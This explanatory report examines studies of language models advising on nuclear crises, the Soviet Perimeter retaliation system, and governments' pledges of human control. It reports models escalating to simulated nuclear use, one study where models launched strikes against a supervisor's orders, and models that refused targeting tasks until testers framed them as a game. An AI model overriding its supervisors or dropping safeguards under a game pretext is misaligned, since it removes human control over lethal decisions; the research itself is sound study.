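Computer Weekly's *AI chooses nuclear escalation in 95% of simulated crises* reported that the models had "launched nuclear strikes" in 95 per cent of games. This figure is easy to misread because Payne used it for two different results. In 95 per cent of games, both sides engaged in nuclear signalling, which could mean only announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration. The same percentage of games had at least one side reach or exceed the level of tactical nuclear use.

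The share of games that included a nuclear strike could be somewhat lower than 95 per cent, but Payne does not report it separately. Two of the options above the threshold are threats to destroy cities, so a player could cross it without firing anything. Payne mentions three occasions when a player made such a threat in a crisis that had not gone nuclear. *Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026), a summary for general readers, says simply that battlefield nuclear weapons were deployed in almost all the games.

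The 95 per cent is also a share of games, and each game had two players. Claude crossed the threshold in 86 per cent of its appearances, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent, an average of 76 per cent. Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* gave about 75 per cent, close to this average, but wrongly reported that no model had voluntarily chosen all-out nuclear war.

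All these numbers are high compared with the human record, since no leader has used a nuclear weapon since 1945. But the models in Payne's game played under a scoring rule that no human leader has faced. On each turn, the side that escalated further generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Keeping the peace earned no reward, and players who showed restraint usually lost. Even so, GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns without either side going beyond nuclear signalling, so the rule did not force every model to escalate.

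### Asking the same question five times

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) was a much larger study, with no opponents or scoring. The researchers wrote 151 short scenarios, 76 about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. They varied the country making the decision and added sentences that raised the pressure, which produced 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times, giving about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, or a threat or use of nuclear force.

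The models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 per cent of their escalation answers. ERNIE and GLM, both Chinese models, had the lowest and highest rates. Nearly all of these answers were threats. Claude never recommended nuclear use, and every other model did so less than 2 per cent of the time.

This result is very different from Payne's, partly because each of his games involved many decisions. The games lasted about 16 turns on average, or about 31 decisions by the two players together. If each decision had an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, almost half the games would include it. The rest of the gap probably comes from the scoring rule and from facing an opponent that was also escalating. A low rate for single answers is therefore not very reassuring if staff consult a model repeatedly during a crisis.

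Jensen and colleagues also found that models often gave different answers to the same prompt. The researchers ran each prompt five times, changing only the order of the options, and all five answers agreed on 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. The rate ranged from 25 per cent for DeepSeek to 72 per cent for Gemini. On 24 per cent of the prompts, a model chose a nuclear option in at least one run and a non-nuclear option in at least one other.

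Suppose a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five when asked about a particular crisis. An officer who asks once will probably not see that recommendation. If three officers ask separately, there is a 49 per cent chance that at least one will receive it. Their commander may think they have found a real disagreement about the crisis, when they have only sampled the same model three times. An official who already favours a threat can also keep asking, with a 67 per cent chance of getting that recommendation within five attempts.

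Human advisers change their minds too, but a leader can ask them what changed. The models' answers changed between runs even though nothing relevant had. A consistent model isn't necessarily safe, either. Gemini was the most consistent of the eight on escalation and also recommended nuclear use most often. Jensen and colleagues did not put their questions to people, so nobody knows whether experts answering the same prompt five times would do better than 43 per cent.

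The models' answers depended heavily on which country was making the decision. Across all the models, a nuclear option was chosen in 31 per cent of answers when that country was North Korea and 10 per cent when it was the United States, in otherwise identical scenarios. Some of this difference may reflect real policy. Pakistan threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack, and some answers about China cited its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. Jensen and colleagues point out that their design cannot show whether such a difference is a sensible distinction or a bias.

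Either way, the difference would matter if analysts used such a model to forecast an adversary's actions. An American team would see many more predictions of nuclear threats if it asked about North Korea than if it asked about the United States. If the team took those predictions as evidence, it would be more likely to believe a later false alarm.

### Calmer settings, and Japanese

Elbaum and Panter thought that calls to restrict language models in national security work were premature, because users can very easily make the models less aggressive. They ran Rivera's wargame with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, and changed its temperature, a setting that controls how random its output is. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 cut the average escalation score by 38 per cent, and lowering it almost to zero cut it by 48 per cent.

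They also tried adding short instructions. Telling the model to write down its thoughts about de-escalation before acting cut the score by 57 per cent. A more neutral instruction, to balance its objectives against the risk of unwanted reactions, cut it by 28 per cent. A brief summary of research on escalation cut it by only 8 per cent. With the de-escalation instruction, the model took no nuclear actions, although it had taken only about six across the ten original games.

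These small changes had large effects, but Elbaum and Panter tested only one model, in a scenario that began peacefully. They also did not measure whether the simulated countries achieved their aims, so a model that conceded every demand would have scored very well. The de-escalation instruction worked because the model followed it, and another staff could just as easily instruct the model to show resolve.

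Another drawback of a low temperature is that it makes a model's answers more alike without making them better founded. An officer who got the same recommendation five times might mistake the repetition for certainty, when a higher temperature would have produced other recommendations too.

Changing the language can matter even more than changing the settings. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models as advisers to a country in the last round of a strategy game. Only that country had nuclear weapons, and launching them guaranteed victory with no risk of retaliation. The prompt did not mention civilians or ethics. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched, with 30 runs for each figure.

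| Position of the model's side | Prompt in English | Prompt in Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Already winning | 40% | 0% |
| Level | 93% | 17% |
| Losing | 97% | 90% |

Gemini Pro 3.1 also launched less often in Japanese than in English when it was already winning, in 13 per cent of runs compared with 53 per cent. In French and Portuguese, it launched in every run when it was winning. Five other models showed no such drop in Japanese and launched in most runs whatever the language.

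The language in which the model reasoned mattered most. When Touchent added an instruction to analyse everything in English, Claude Sonnet's launch rate in the winning position rose from 40 to 93 per cent. When the same English prompt told it to reason in Japanese, the rate was 37 per cent. Touchent suggests that Japanese has a family of words formed around the atomic bombings, which may bring human suffering into the model's reasoning. This is plausible, but outsiders can't inspect the training data to check it.

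Relying on Japanese prompts as a safeguard would be unwise, since they did not change how most developers' models behaved and nobody is sure why they changed the others. The more practical worry is that the same program might give allies different advice about the same crisis if American and Japanese officers each asked it the same question in their own language.

### How much can a simulation show?

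Many people first object that the models may know they are playing a game. Touchent presented the task as a board game because several models refused to answer direct questions about launching a nuclear strike. The launch rates therefore show how readily the models would use a nuclear strike to win a game, but may not show how they would respond to a real request. Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026) reports a similar effect in a November test that did not involve nuclear weapons. Models that had refused to find people and targets in drone and satellite images did so once the testers led them to think it was a game.

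This makes the simulations less reliable as predictions of real behaviour, and it also weakens the case for relying on refusals. Armed forces plan by running exercises, and a model usually cannot check whether a prompt describes an exercise or a real crisis. An officer could get past a refusal, perhaps unintentionally, by calling a real crisis an exercise.

The lists of options may also steer the answers. Jensen and colleagues tested this by repeating some of their questions with "None of the above" as an extra choice. Models chose it in 19 per cent of the escalation answers and 39 per cent of the others. When they did, they mostly combined the listed options or attached conditions to them, such as diplomacy backed by pressure. At least one of two reviewers judged 28 of the 40 proposed alternatives to be close to the model's usual choice. Eight of the rest were more restrained or cooperative,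 and four were more forceful. Fixed lists thus seem to distort the results somewhat but not to cause them.

The problem may be more serious for Payne's finding that no model made a concession. Apart from a ceasefire offer, nearly all the concessions Payne let models choose were one-sided, such as pulling troops back or surrendering. Real leaders usually want something in return. The Cuban missile crisis ended after John F. Kennedy privately agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey while the Soviet Union removed its own from Cuba. None of Payne's options offered such an exchange. When Jensen and colleagues let models write their own answers to arms-control questions, all 14 that rejected the listed options proposed conditional cooperation.

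Few human results are available to compare with those of the models. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that wargames exist to study human judgement, so a game between two language models is evidence of how language models behave but very little evidence of how people would behave in a nuclear crisis. They add that human players may be more willing to use nuclear weapons in a game than real leaders would be. Lamparth's study is useful because people and models faced the same scenario. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) instead compares eight models with the behaviour of states in territorial disputes involving superpowers from 1945 to 2015. This comparison is rougher because those governments had other options and real lives at stake. People have not yet played Payne's game under the same rules, so nobody knows how much of the escalation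 is peculiar to machines.

Panda and Reddie also suggest that models escalate because of the texts they learn from. The published literature on nuclear strategy, including Schelling and Kahn, contains much more about threats and resolve than about how to stop a war or live with a defeat. Governments exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons in public because deterrence depends on it, and express their doubts in private, where no model can learn from them. This explanation is reasonable but does not account for the differences between models that presumably learned from many of the same books. Payne suspects that training on human feedback gave GPT-5.2 a restraint that enough pressure could override, though he could not confirm this from outside OpenAI. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) ran their own wargame with AI players and concluded that the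 source of the escalation is still unknown.

GPT-5.2 took part in three of these experiments, which makes it possible to see how much the design matters.

| Experiment | GPT-5.2's task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Answer a multiple-choice question about a crisis | Recommended nuclear use in under 2% of answers |
| Payne, open-ended games | Lead a country for up to 40 turns | Reached the tactical nuclear level in 1 of 6 appearances |
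| Payne, games with deadlines | Lead a country for 12 to 20 turns | Reached it in 8 of 8 appearances |
| Touchent | Choose the last move against an opponent that could not retaliate | Launched in 93–100% of runs |

The results measure different things, so the percentages are not strictly comparable, and none of them alone measures GPT-5.2's general willingness to use nuclear weapons. A buyer would think the model very cautious from the multiple-choice test alone, but very dangerous from the board game alone.

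### Newer models

Developers have replaced most of these models since the experiments. Payne expected this and listed it as a limitation of his study. But earlier improvements did not clearly make models less prone to escalate. In 2025 Xu and colleagues tested 12 models more recent than Rivera's, including some designed to reason at length before answering. According to Fujimoto and Benz, the extra reasoning did not reduce the risk, and in some cases models launched simulated nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders.

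Two tests published in November 2026 used current models, but neither repeated Payne's long games. The Vals AI test, which included GPT-6 Astra, dealt with finding targets. The other was an informal experiment. In *I gave five AIs the nuclear button* (2026), the writer Samuel Fitoussi asked models to imagine leading a country whose enemy was about to kill 1,000 of its civilians. The only way to prevent this was to destroy a missile battery at once, which would kill 1,000 civilians on the other side.

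Claude Sonnet 5.5's answer depended heavily on the civilians' nationality. Out of 32 runs for each nationality, it ordered the strike in none when they were American, 21 when they came from a fictional country, and 27 when they were Chinese. Fitoussi then had it play each side of a confrontation between China and the United States, changing only the names. It struck China in 10 of 12 runs when playing the United States, but never struck the United States when playing China. The pattern was weaker in Claude Haiku 5.5 and absent in Claude Opus 5.5, both from the same developer.

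This was one person's experiment with a few invented situations, but the differences are too large to be chance, and they fit what Jensen and colleagues found about older models and country names. The pattern is also the opposite of what a leader would need to understand a rival. A model that never expects China to strike the United States, but usually expects the United States to strike China, would give an American president a strange picture of the crisis. Rerunning Payne's games, for which he has published the code, would be a fairly cheap way to find out whether late-2026 models would still use nuclear weapons before a deadline.

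Simulations leave some uncertainty about the systems that armed forces actually use. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), which tested models on military decisions, cautions that such results do not directly predict real-world behaviour. They also do not predict how a model would behave after further training for military use. Outsiders have no access to that training, which could make a model either more or less aggressive.

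### What this means for advice to leaders

None of these researchers proposes letting a language model decide on nuclear use. Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026), which announced a benchmark built with the Center for Strategic and International Studies, states that AI should not make nuclear decisions. The realistic use is to advise people, and Payne expects models to support human strategists and also to take part in combat decisions at lower levels of conflict.

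It is unclear whether Payne's deadlines or the threat to the nation's survival made GPT-5.2 more aggressive, but this matters less for using a model as an adviser than it does for science. A president who has been told of incoming missiles faces both, and a truthful description of the situation would include both. A model with the same tendency would give its most aggressive advice when the president had the least time to question it, and the staff would have had no warning from months of cautious answers to routine questions.

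Leaders would also need to know how their staff had phrased the question. In Jensen and colleagues' study, adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike raised the share of nuclear answers by about 4 to 8 percentage points in three of the eight models. Changing the country had a larger effect, and in Touchent's game the language the model reasoned in had an even larger one. A briefing that reported only the AI's recommendation would omit these effects. Staff could ask several times, swap the countries and report how much the answers varied. If a recommendation to strike disappears when they swap the countries, they should be able to explain which real difference between the countries justifies it.

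Jensen and colleagues worry that tools that suggest nuclear threats this often could help make such threats seem normal. Most of the answers were still non-nuclear, and a leader can reject a suggestion. But automation bias affects even experts, and a nuclear threat may seem moderate when listed next to a nuclear strike.

A model that gives five different answers to the same question is a poor source of recommendations, but it could be quite useful for suggesting possibilities. Panda and Reddie see a role for language models in helping human players of wargames think through how an adversary might respond. Staff could also use one to look for compromises that nobody had considered. Varying answers don't matter much here, because people will judge each on its merits.

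Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, warn that current AI systems could overwhelm decision-makers with information in a crisis and amplify their blind spots. A president with seven minutes to decide could not examine ten possibilities, and might choose the one that fitted what he or she already feared.

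## Why might a state automate retaliation?

A president with seven minutes to decide whether to retaliate could be killed before the time runs out. A government that fears this can decide its response in advance and leave machines, or officers far from the capital, to carry it out. The Soviet Union did so in the 1980s with Perimeter, better known in the West as the Dead Hand, a system designed to launch the country's surviving missiles after an attack had killed the leadership.

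### How Perimeter worked

On 13 November 1984 American intelligence tracked two Soviet long-range missiles that took off 40 minutes apart, in what looked like a routine test. The first missile carried a transmitter that ordered the second to launch, according to *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993), which drew on interviews with Russians who had designed and operated the system.

The sequence below combines Blair's account, an interview with the journalist Nicholas Thompson carried by KPBS (2009), and *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026).

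1. During a crisis, the General Staff switches the system on by sending a message to a special radio station. The message contains part of the codes that unlock the missiles.
2. Sensors look for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, such as radiation, seismic shock and changes in air pressure.
3. If they find any, the system checks whether it can still reach the leadership. If it can, it shuts itself off and leaves the decision to them.
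4. If the line is dead, the power to launch passes to a fairly junior officer in a protected bunker.
5. The station radios the order to command rockets up to 600 miles away. In a flight of about 30 minutes, these rockets pass over the missile fields and transmit the order directly to the missiles, so local crews need not do anything.

People therefore remained in the system to switch it on and staff the bunker, but sources disagree about how much the bunker crew decided. Thompson described an officer who gained the ability to launch. Blair wrote that a small team only had to carry out "certain mechanical procedures". Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Soviet missile forces, went further, saying in a 1992 interview that there was "no need for anyone to push a button" (printed in Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*, 1995).

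Another retired general, Andrian Danilevich, told the same researchers that the Soviet Union had explored a fully automatic trigger but halted the work because it was too dangerous and unreliable. Several other officials said that the military had deployed the trigger but would activate it only in a crisis (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009, *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*). Danilevich's version fits better with the accounts of a crew in a bunker, but all of these are recollections. Even if an officer did make the final decision, he would have had little to base it on except the sensor readings and the silence from Moscow.

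Russia still has the system. *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems* (Ryabikhin, 2019) reports that the commander of the missile forces confirmed in 2011 that Perimeter was on combat duty. It also mentions an unconfirmed claim that AI software runs Perimeter's central component. The system's capabilities are unknown.

In September 2026, Danwatch's *Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system* (2026) prompted many news stories about the return of the Dead Hand. According to The Insider's *Times report says Russia reactivated its "Dead Hand" nuclear retaliation system* (2026), the evidence came from procurement records for a command bunker that Russia has greatly expanded in recent years inside Mount Kosvinsky Kamen, in the Urals. Esina's *Russia has modernised its "Perimeter" nuclear retaliation system* (2026), which covered the findings for the Russian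 government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta, says that large amounts of building material went to the site between 2018 and 2024. It quotes the American arms control specialist Jeffrey Lewis, who thinks Russia is worried about growing US capabilities, and a Norwegian lecturer who connects the work with the American use of bunker-busting bombs in Iran.

Podvig (2026), in *Is the Dead Hand back?*, objects that the system was never deactivated, so it cannot have been reactivated. He accepts that Russia recently completed a significant upgrade of the bunker, but sees no sign that it changed the basic principles of Russian command. He also does not think the upgrade shows paranoia, since any nuclear power needs a command system that can survive an attack.

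Podvig's reading seems the better one. Procurement records can show construction, but not a change in the launch rules. The word "active" also causes confusion, because Perimeter can be staffed and in working order without anyone having sent the command that enables it. Podvig writes that leaders could issue this "preliminary command" once early warning had detected an attack, whereas Korobushin and Thompson spoke of switching the system on during a crisis. The difference matters because a crisis can last for months, while a missile attack is over in about half an hour.

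### Retaliation without haste

The obvious reason to build such a system is to ensure retaliation. An enemy would have less reason to kill the leadership in a surprise attack if doing so would not prevent punishment. Thompson thought Perimeter also restrained the Soviet leaders themselves. If they were sure that someone would retaliate after their deaths, they could wait to see whether a warning was real. For that reason, he believed the system had made the world safer overall.

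The earlier calculation about exposed missiles shows how this could work. Suppose four-fifths of a country's missiles would survive an attack, but there is only a one-in-eight chance that anyone would be left to order their launch. By waiting, the leader would lose nine-tenths of the country's retaliation on average. If Perimeter were certain to deliver the order, the loss would fall to one-fifth. A leader who considers a mistaken launch five times as bad as losing the whole force would then need to be 96 per cent sure that an attack was real before launching, up from 85 per cent. With Perimeter, that leader would wait out an alarm that had a 91 per cent chance of being real.

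It is much less clear whether Soviet leaders became more patient. Korobushin, who was responsible for the missile forces' control systems, said their main objective was to be able to launch as soon as they detected an American launch. The missiles in silos could fire within 60 seconds of an order, and the order took 13 seconds to reach every launch site. Podvig, however, writes that from the early 1970s the Soviet Union mainly planned to absorb an attack and then retaliate. The Soviet Union evidently paid for both options, and Perimeter only made waiting less risky. Petrov's false alarm came a year before the 1984 test, so it is not evidence either way. It is not known whether the system influenced Boris Yeltsin during the rocket alarm of 1995.

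The Soviet government also kept Perimeter secret. Nobody told George Shultz, the US secretary of state when it entered service, and according to Thompson even the Soviet Union's own arms negotiators did not know about it. Thompson's interviewer found it odd to hide a deterrent. Thompson replied that the Soviet government was extremely secretive, that the Americans might have found a way to disable or trick the system, and that its purpose was to restrain Soviet leaders. Restraining them did not require an enemy to know about the system, whereas deterring an attack did.

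### A threat that its author cannot withdraw

The other main argument for automation works only if the enemy knows about the automation. A threat of nuclear war against a country that can retaliate is hard to make credible, because carrying it out would be suicidal. Schelling argued that a state can instead threaten to raise the risk of a disaster that neither side wants. He imagined two climbers tied together. One climber can't credibly threaten to jump, but can move closer to the edge, where both might slip.

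Schwartz and Horowitz apply this to computers. A leader who has promised to use nuclear weapons may reconsider when the moment comes, but a program will not unless someone has programmed it to. They quote the political scientist Dan Reiter's observation that "a computer is untroubled if an action is genocidal or suicidal".

In the simplest version, a threat works if:

perceived probability of attack × target's loss > value of the stake

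Suppose a nuclear attack would be 20 times as bad for the target as giving up whatever is in dispute. The target should back down if it thinks the chance of attack if it refuses is above 5 per cent. It will stand firm if it puts the chance that a human leader would attack at 3 per cent, but give in if automation raises that chance to 10 per cent.

But an automatic system can also launch by mistake on any day it is switched on. If the chance of a mistaken launch is 1 in 10,000 a day, the risk over a year is 1 − 0.9999³⁶⁵, or about 3.6 per cent, and over ten years it is about 31 per cent. If the threatening state would lose 20 times the stake in a mistaken launch, its expected loss from running the system for a year is about 70 per cent of what it hopes to win.

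Over a 30-day crisis, the risk is only 0.3 per cent and the expected loss about 6 per cent of the stake, which could tempt a leader who wanted a quick victory. This assumes that the system makes no more errors in a crisis than in peacetime. If errors became ten times as common, the expected loss would rise to almost 60 per cent of the stake. Crises also have no clear start or end. Vitalii Kataev, who worked in the Communist Party's defence department, recalled that he and his colleagues had considered the early 1980s "a pre-wartime period". At the peacetime error rate, a system left on for three such years would have a 10 per cent chance of launching by mistake.

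The simple formula also leaves out what happens to a target that gives in. The target has a reason to comply only if doing so makes it safer, so the first term should be the chance of attack if it resists minus the chance if it complies. A machine that might fire by mistake in either case raises both chances. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that fear of an accident could push a target to back down, but this makes sense only if the other side would switch the machine off once the target did so.

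### Testing automated threats on politicians and the public

No state has openly used an automated launch system to get its way, so Schwartz and Horowitz ran preregistered experiments in Britain. Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. In the scenario, Vladimir Putin then threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO was using missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia.

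In one version, Putin kept control of the decision. In the other, he announced that an AI system would launch automatically if Russia's early-warning sensors detected a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. Participants also read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the order and, in the automated version, that Russia had turned the system on.

The first study, in September 2023, involved 800 members of the public, and its wording stated that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz thought this might exaggerate the effect, so they removed the sentence for the second study, with about 1,060 people, in February 2024. The third, in October 2024, used the milder wording with 117 Members of Parliament (MPs). Because this group was small, each MP responded to both threats, in random order. The table shows the effect of the automated threat compared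 with the one Putin controlled.

| Measure | Public, 2023 | Public, 2024 | MPs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance that Russia would carry out the threat | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No significant difference; about 39% for both |
| Support for defying the threat | Lower | No significant difference | About 9 points lower |
| Perceived chance of a mistaken launch | More than 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

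In the first study, 20 per cent of people strongly opposed defying the automated threat, compared with 10.9 per cent for the threat Putin controlled. But under both threats, between 42 and 47 per cent still supported defying Putin.

Schwartz and Horowitz themselves call the evidence "somewhat inconsistent". The second study found that the automated threat was more believable but did not find that it worked better. The MPs were less willing to defy the automated threat, although they did not find it more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz offer two plausible explanations for the MPs' response, neither of which the study tested. The MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved, and so preferred to avoid the worst outcome. Or they may have thought that an unprecedented machine would give them a better excuse for backing down.

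In the first study, automation raised the perceived chance of an attack by about 12 percentage points if NATO resisted, but it raised the perceived chance of a mistaken attack by slightly more if NATO complied. Under the refined formula, this gave people no additional reason to comply, yet they became more reluctant to resist. They may not have treated the two percentages as comparable. They may also simply have found the machine frightening, in which case the effect might fade as people got used to such a system.

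An earlier version of the paper, *Out of the Loop* (2025), gives more detail on a third kind of threat, a vague warning from Putin that did not mention nuclear weapons. All participants in that analysis read this warning first. When the threat became explicitly nuclear, the share of the public in the first study who thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO defied it rose from 35 to 56 per cent, and support for defying Putin fell from 54 to 45 per cent. Among MPs, making the threat explicit reduced willingness to defy it by 0.39 points on a seven-point scale, and automating it reduced willingness by only another 0.18. A leader could therefore get most of the benefit by making an explicit nuclear threat without automating it.

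Automated threats also backfired in some ways. Compared with the vague warning, they made the public see Russia as more dangerous, increased support for military spending and reduced support for nuclear disarmament. The explicit threat under Putin's control did much the same, and Schwartz and Horowitz found no significant additional effect from automation on these measures. They suspect opinions were already too hostile to shift much. Russia would gain its advantage in the crisis immediately, but a rearmed opponent would only become a problem years later.

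In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, a simpler account of the results for a general audience, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) write that automated threats were more credible and made respondents more willing to back down. This overstates the results for the MPs, who are closest to the people who would decide. The experiments also removed what may be the largest obstacle for a real leader, proving that the system is on, since a leader who claimed to have given up control might be lying. Schwartz and Horowitz reply that even a small chance that the claim was true could add to the pressure, but they have not yet tested this.

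### Should the United States build one?

Perimeter was defensive in that it was supposed to act only after a nuclear attack. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued for an American system with a similar purpose in War on the Rocks in 2019, and returned to the idea in a later article. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, Lowther and McGiffin worry that hypersonic weapons, stealthy cruise missiles and nuclear-armed underwater drones leave very little time to respond. A first strike might cripple American nuclear command before anyone could order retaliation, and an enemy who believed this would be more tempted to attack. They concluded that the United States may need "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence".

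Time is short, but American submarines could still retaliate later if someone were left to give the order, and the United States has had ways to ensure that someone would be, without relying on a machine. During the Cold War it kept a command post in the air around the clock, and told the Soviet Union about it. According to Blair, American commanders also had authority to order retaliation if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. Much the same conditions would have triggered Perimeter. A commander might act rashly or without good cause, but could also look for an innocent explanation of the silence.

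ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a conversation with two former US officials, argues that Russia needs an automated nuclear chain of command but the United States does not. Geography partly supports this. Burr and Savranskaya note that the Soviet Union could not easily deploy submarines and so relied on large land-based missiles, and Moscow's radars give it less time to confirm an attack.

Critics also doubt that the technology would be safe enough. Schwartz and Horowitz point to the Boeing 737 MAX, whose automatic flight-control software caused fatal crashes in 2018 and 2019, even though engineers had far more data on flying than anyone has on nuclear war. A system that had learned from data could also fail in less predictable ways than Perimeter, which followed fixed rules. Hackers might try to trigger or prevent a launch, and keeping the system off the internet would not rule this out, as the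 American and Israeli cyberattack on Iran's Natanz nuclear plant showed. Even Cox and Williams, among the more optimistic writers on AI in nuclear warning, insist that "we cannot outsource nuclear decision-making".

The risks and benefits of automated retaliation depend heavily on what triggers the system. A system that waits for signs of nuclear explosions, such as ground shaking and radiation, would not respond to most of the false alarms on record, including those caused by sunlight on clouds and a faulty chip. But it would do little about the lack of time that worries Lowther and McGiffin, because it would not save missiles that the attack destroyed. A system that fired on warning could save them, but a false alarm could then start a war without anyone having the chance to question it. The hypothetical Russian system in the experiments was even more dangerous, because a conventional air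 strike would have been enough to trigger it.

A system that waits for explosions can still respond in error. When Korobushin's interviewer asked whether an earthquake could trigger Perimeter by accident, he answered only that the system was not switched on. A single warhead launched by mistake, or by a third country, might also set off the sensors and cut communications with the capital. Surviving leaders could ask who had fired it and whether more were coming, whereas Perimeter, as Blair described it, would have launched a massive salvo.

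Chris McGuire, one of the officials ChinaTalk interviewed, thinks only the president should be able to order the first use of nuclear weapons. After nuclear weapons have been launched, he expects AI to make many decisions, potentially including some about further nuclear use. A dead hand would operate at that stage, so a government's pledge to keep nuclear weapons under human control could still allow one unless the pledge also covers retaliation.

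## What have governments promised about human control?

Most government promises of human control are a single sentence long, and small differences in wording can determine whether a promise would rule out an automatic retaliation system.

### The wording of the promises

In the *Nuclear Posture Review* (2022), its statement of nuclear policy, the Biden administration said it would keep a human "in the loop" for "all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to begin or end the use of nuclear weapons. Britain's *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2022) promised that "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times", regardless of how the country used AI in its strategic systems. That summer, in a paper for a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States, Britain and France promised "human control and involvement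 for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" about nuclear use.

Because the American and joint promises include the word "informing", they extend human control beyond the launch order to the information behind it, which might include a missile warning. But they cover only "critical" actions, and each government decides for itself which actions those are.

The British sentence mentions only political control, but "at all times" seems to include the time after an attack has killed the leadership. For that case, each prime minister writes letters, kept in safes aboard Britain's missile submarines, that tell the commanders what to do. A person makes that decision in advance, so a determined lawyer could argue that a machine following a prime minister's written rule was under human political control too. The American sentence has a different gap, because it concerns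 decisions by the president, and a dead hand would act when there was no president to decide.

On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This was important because China had not made such a statement with the United States before. The statement was narrower than the 2022 promises because it did not cover the information a leader uses to decide. A leader could also claim to be keeping the commitment after switching on a system like the Soviet Union's Perimeter during a crisis.

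The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, which Biden signed a month later, makes it US policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". The safeguards it lists are the working of the weapons, the checking of messages from commanders, and the principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". A positive action is something a person must do, such as turning a key, so silence or a missed deadline would not count. The act sets a stricter standard for carrying out an order than the other promises do, but it doesn't mention early warning. The provision would also be hard to enforce in court because it is a statement of policy.

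For other weapons, the main American rule is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This does not mean that a human must approve each shot, although people often read it that way. American officials have explained that the appropriate level can vary with the weapon and the situation, and that judgement can consist of deciding when and where to use a weapon that then picks its own targets. The directive requires senior officials to review most such weapons before development and again before use. It does not cover software that only gives advice, and the Pentagon can change it without asking Congress.

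In 2025, SIPRI reported that just over half of the nine nuclear-armed states, or five, had promised human control. A later count found seven. The increase does not necessarily mean that two more governments made promises. The total depends on what one accepts as a promise, so the wording of the promises is more informative than their number. When the UN General Assembly took note of such statements in December 2025, it named only China, France, the United Kingdom and the United States. A looser count might include a diplomat's remark in a debate, or a doctrine that reserves the launch decision for the head of state.

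### A vote that no nuclear-armed state supported

The UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), on 1 December 2025. Klare's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (2025) describes it as the Assembly's first attempt to deal with AI in nuclear command. The resolution demands that humans keep control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including any that use AI. It also urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies affirming that these systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". It urges them to put those policies into practice and, as far as national security allows, tell other states how they do so.

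The resolution is not legally binding. It asks "nuclear-weapon states" to publish policies, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty uses that term for only five countries, so India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea could argue that the request does not apply to them.

The Assembly adopted the text by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the opponents. Six have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. The others were Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. According to an analysis by RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, China, India and Pakistan abstained, so no nuclear-armed state voted in favour.

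The American, British and French votes look odd, since all three governments had already promised something similar. France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), delivered for all three after the committee vote, gave as one reason that the resolution did "not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI. The three governments then repeated their 2022 promise, so the Trump administration has endorsed that wording too.

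The complaint about benefits has some basis. The resolution mentions that AI could help with disarmament, such as by checking that states have kept their commitments, but not that it could make warnings more accurate. Japan abstained because it wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities, and Switzerland voted in favour but thought the text could have said more about how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war, according to the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025).

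This was probably not the whole reason. The three governments had promised human control over critical actions, and they decide which actions are critical. The resolution calls for human control over entire systems, and a program that filters satellite data is part of such a system whether or not its owner considers it critical. It also calls on governments to show how they put their policies into practice. RSIS suggests that the nuclear-armed states wanted to stop even a non-binding text from creating expectations about their behaviour. Britain and France were willing to discuss military AI at the UN, and on the same day both co-sponsored a broader resolution on the subject, which passed by 167 votes to 5.

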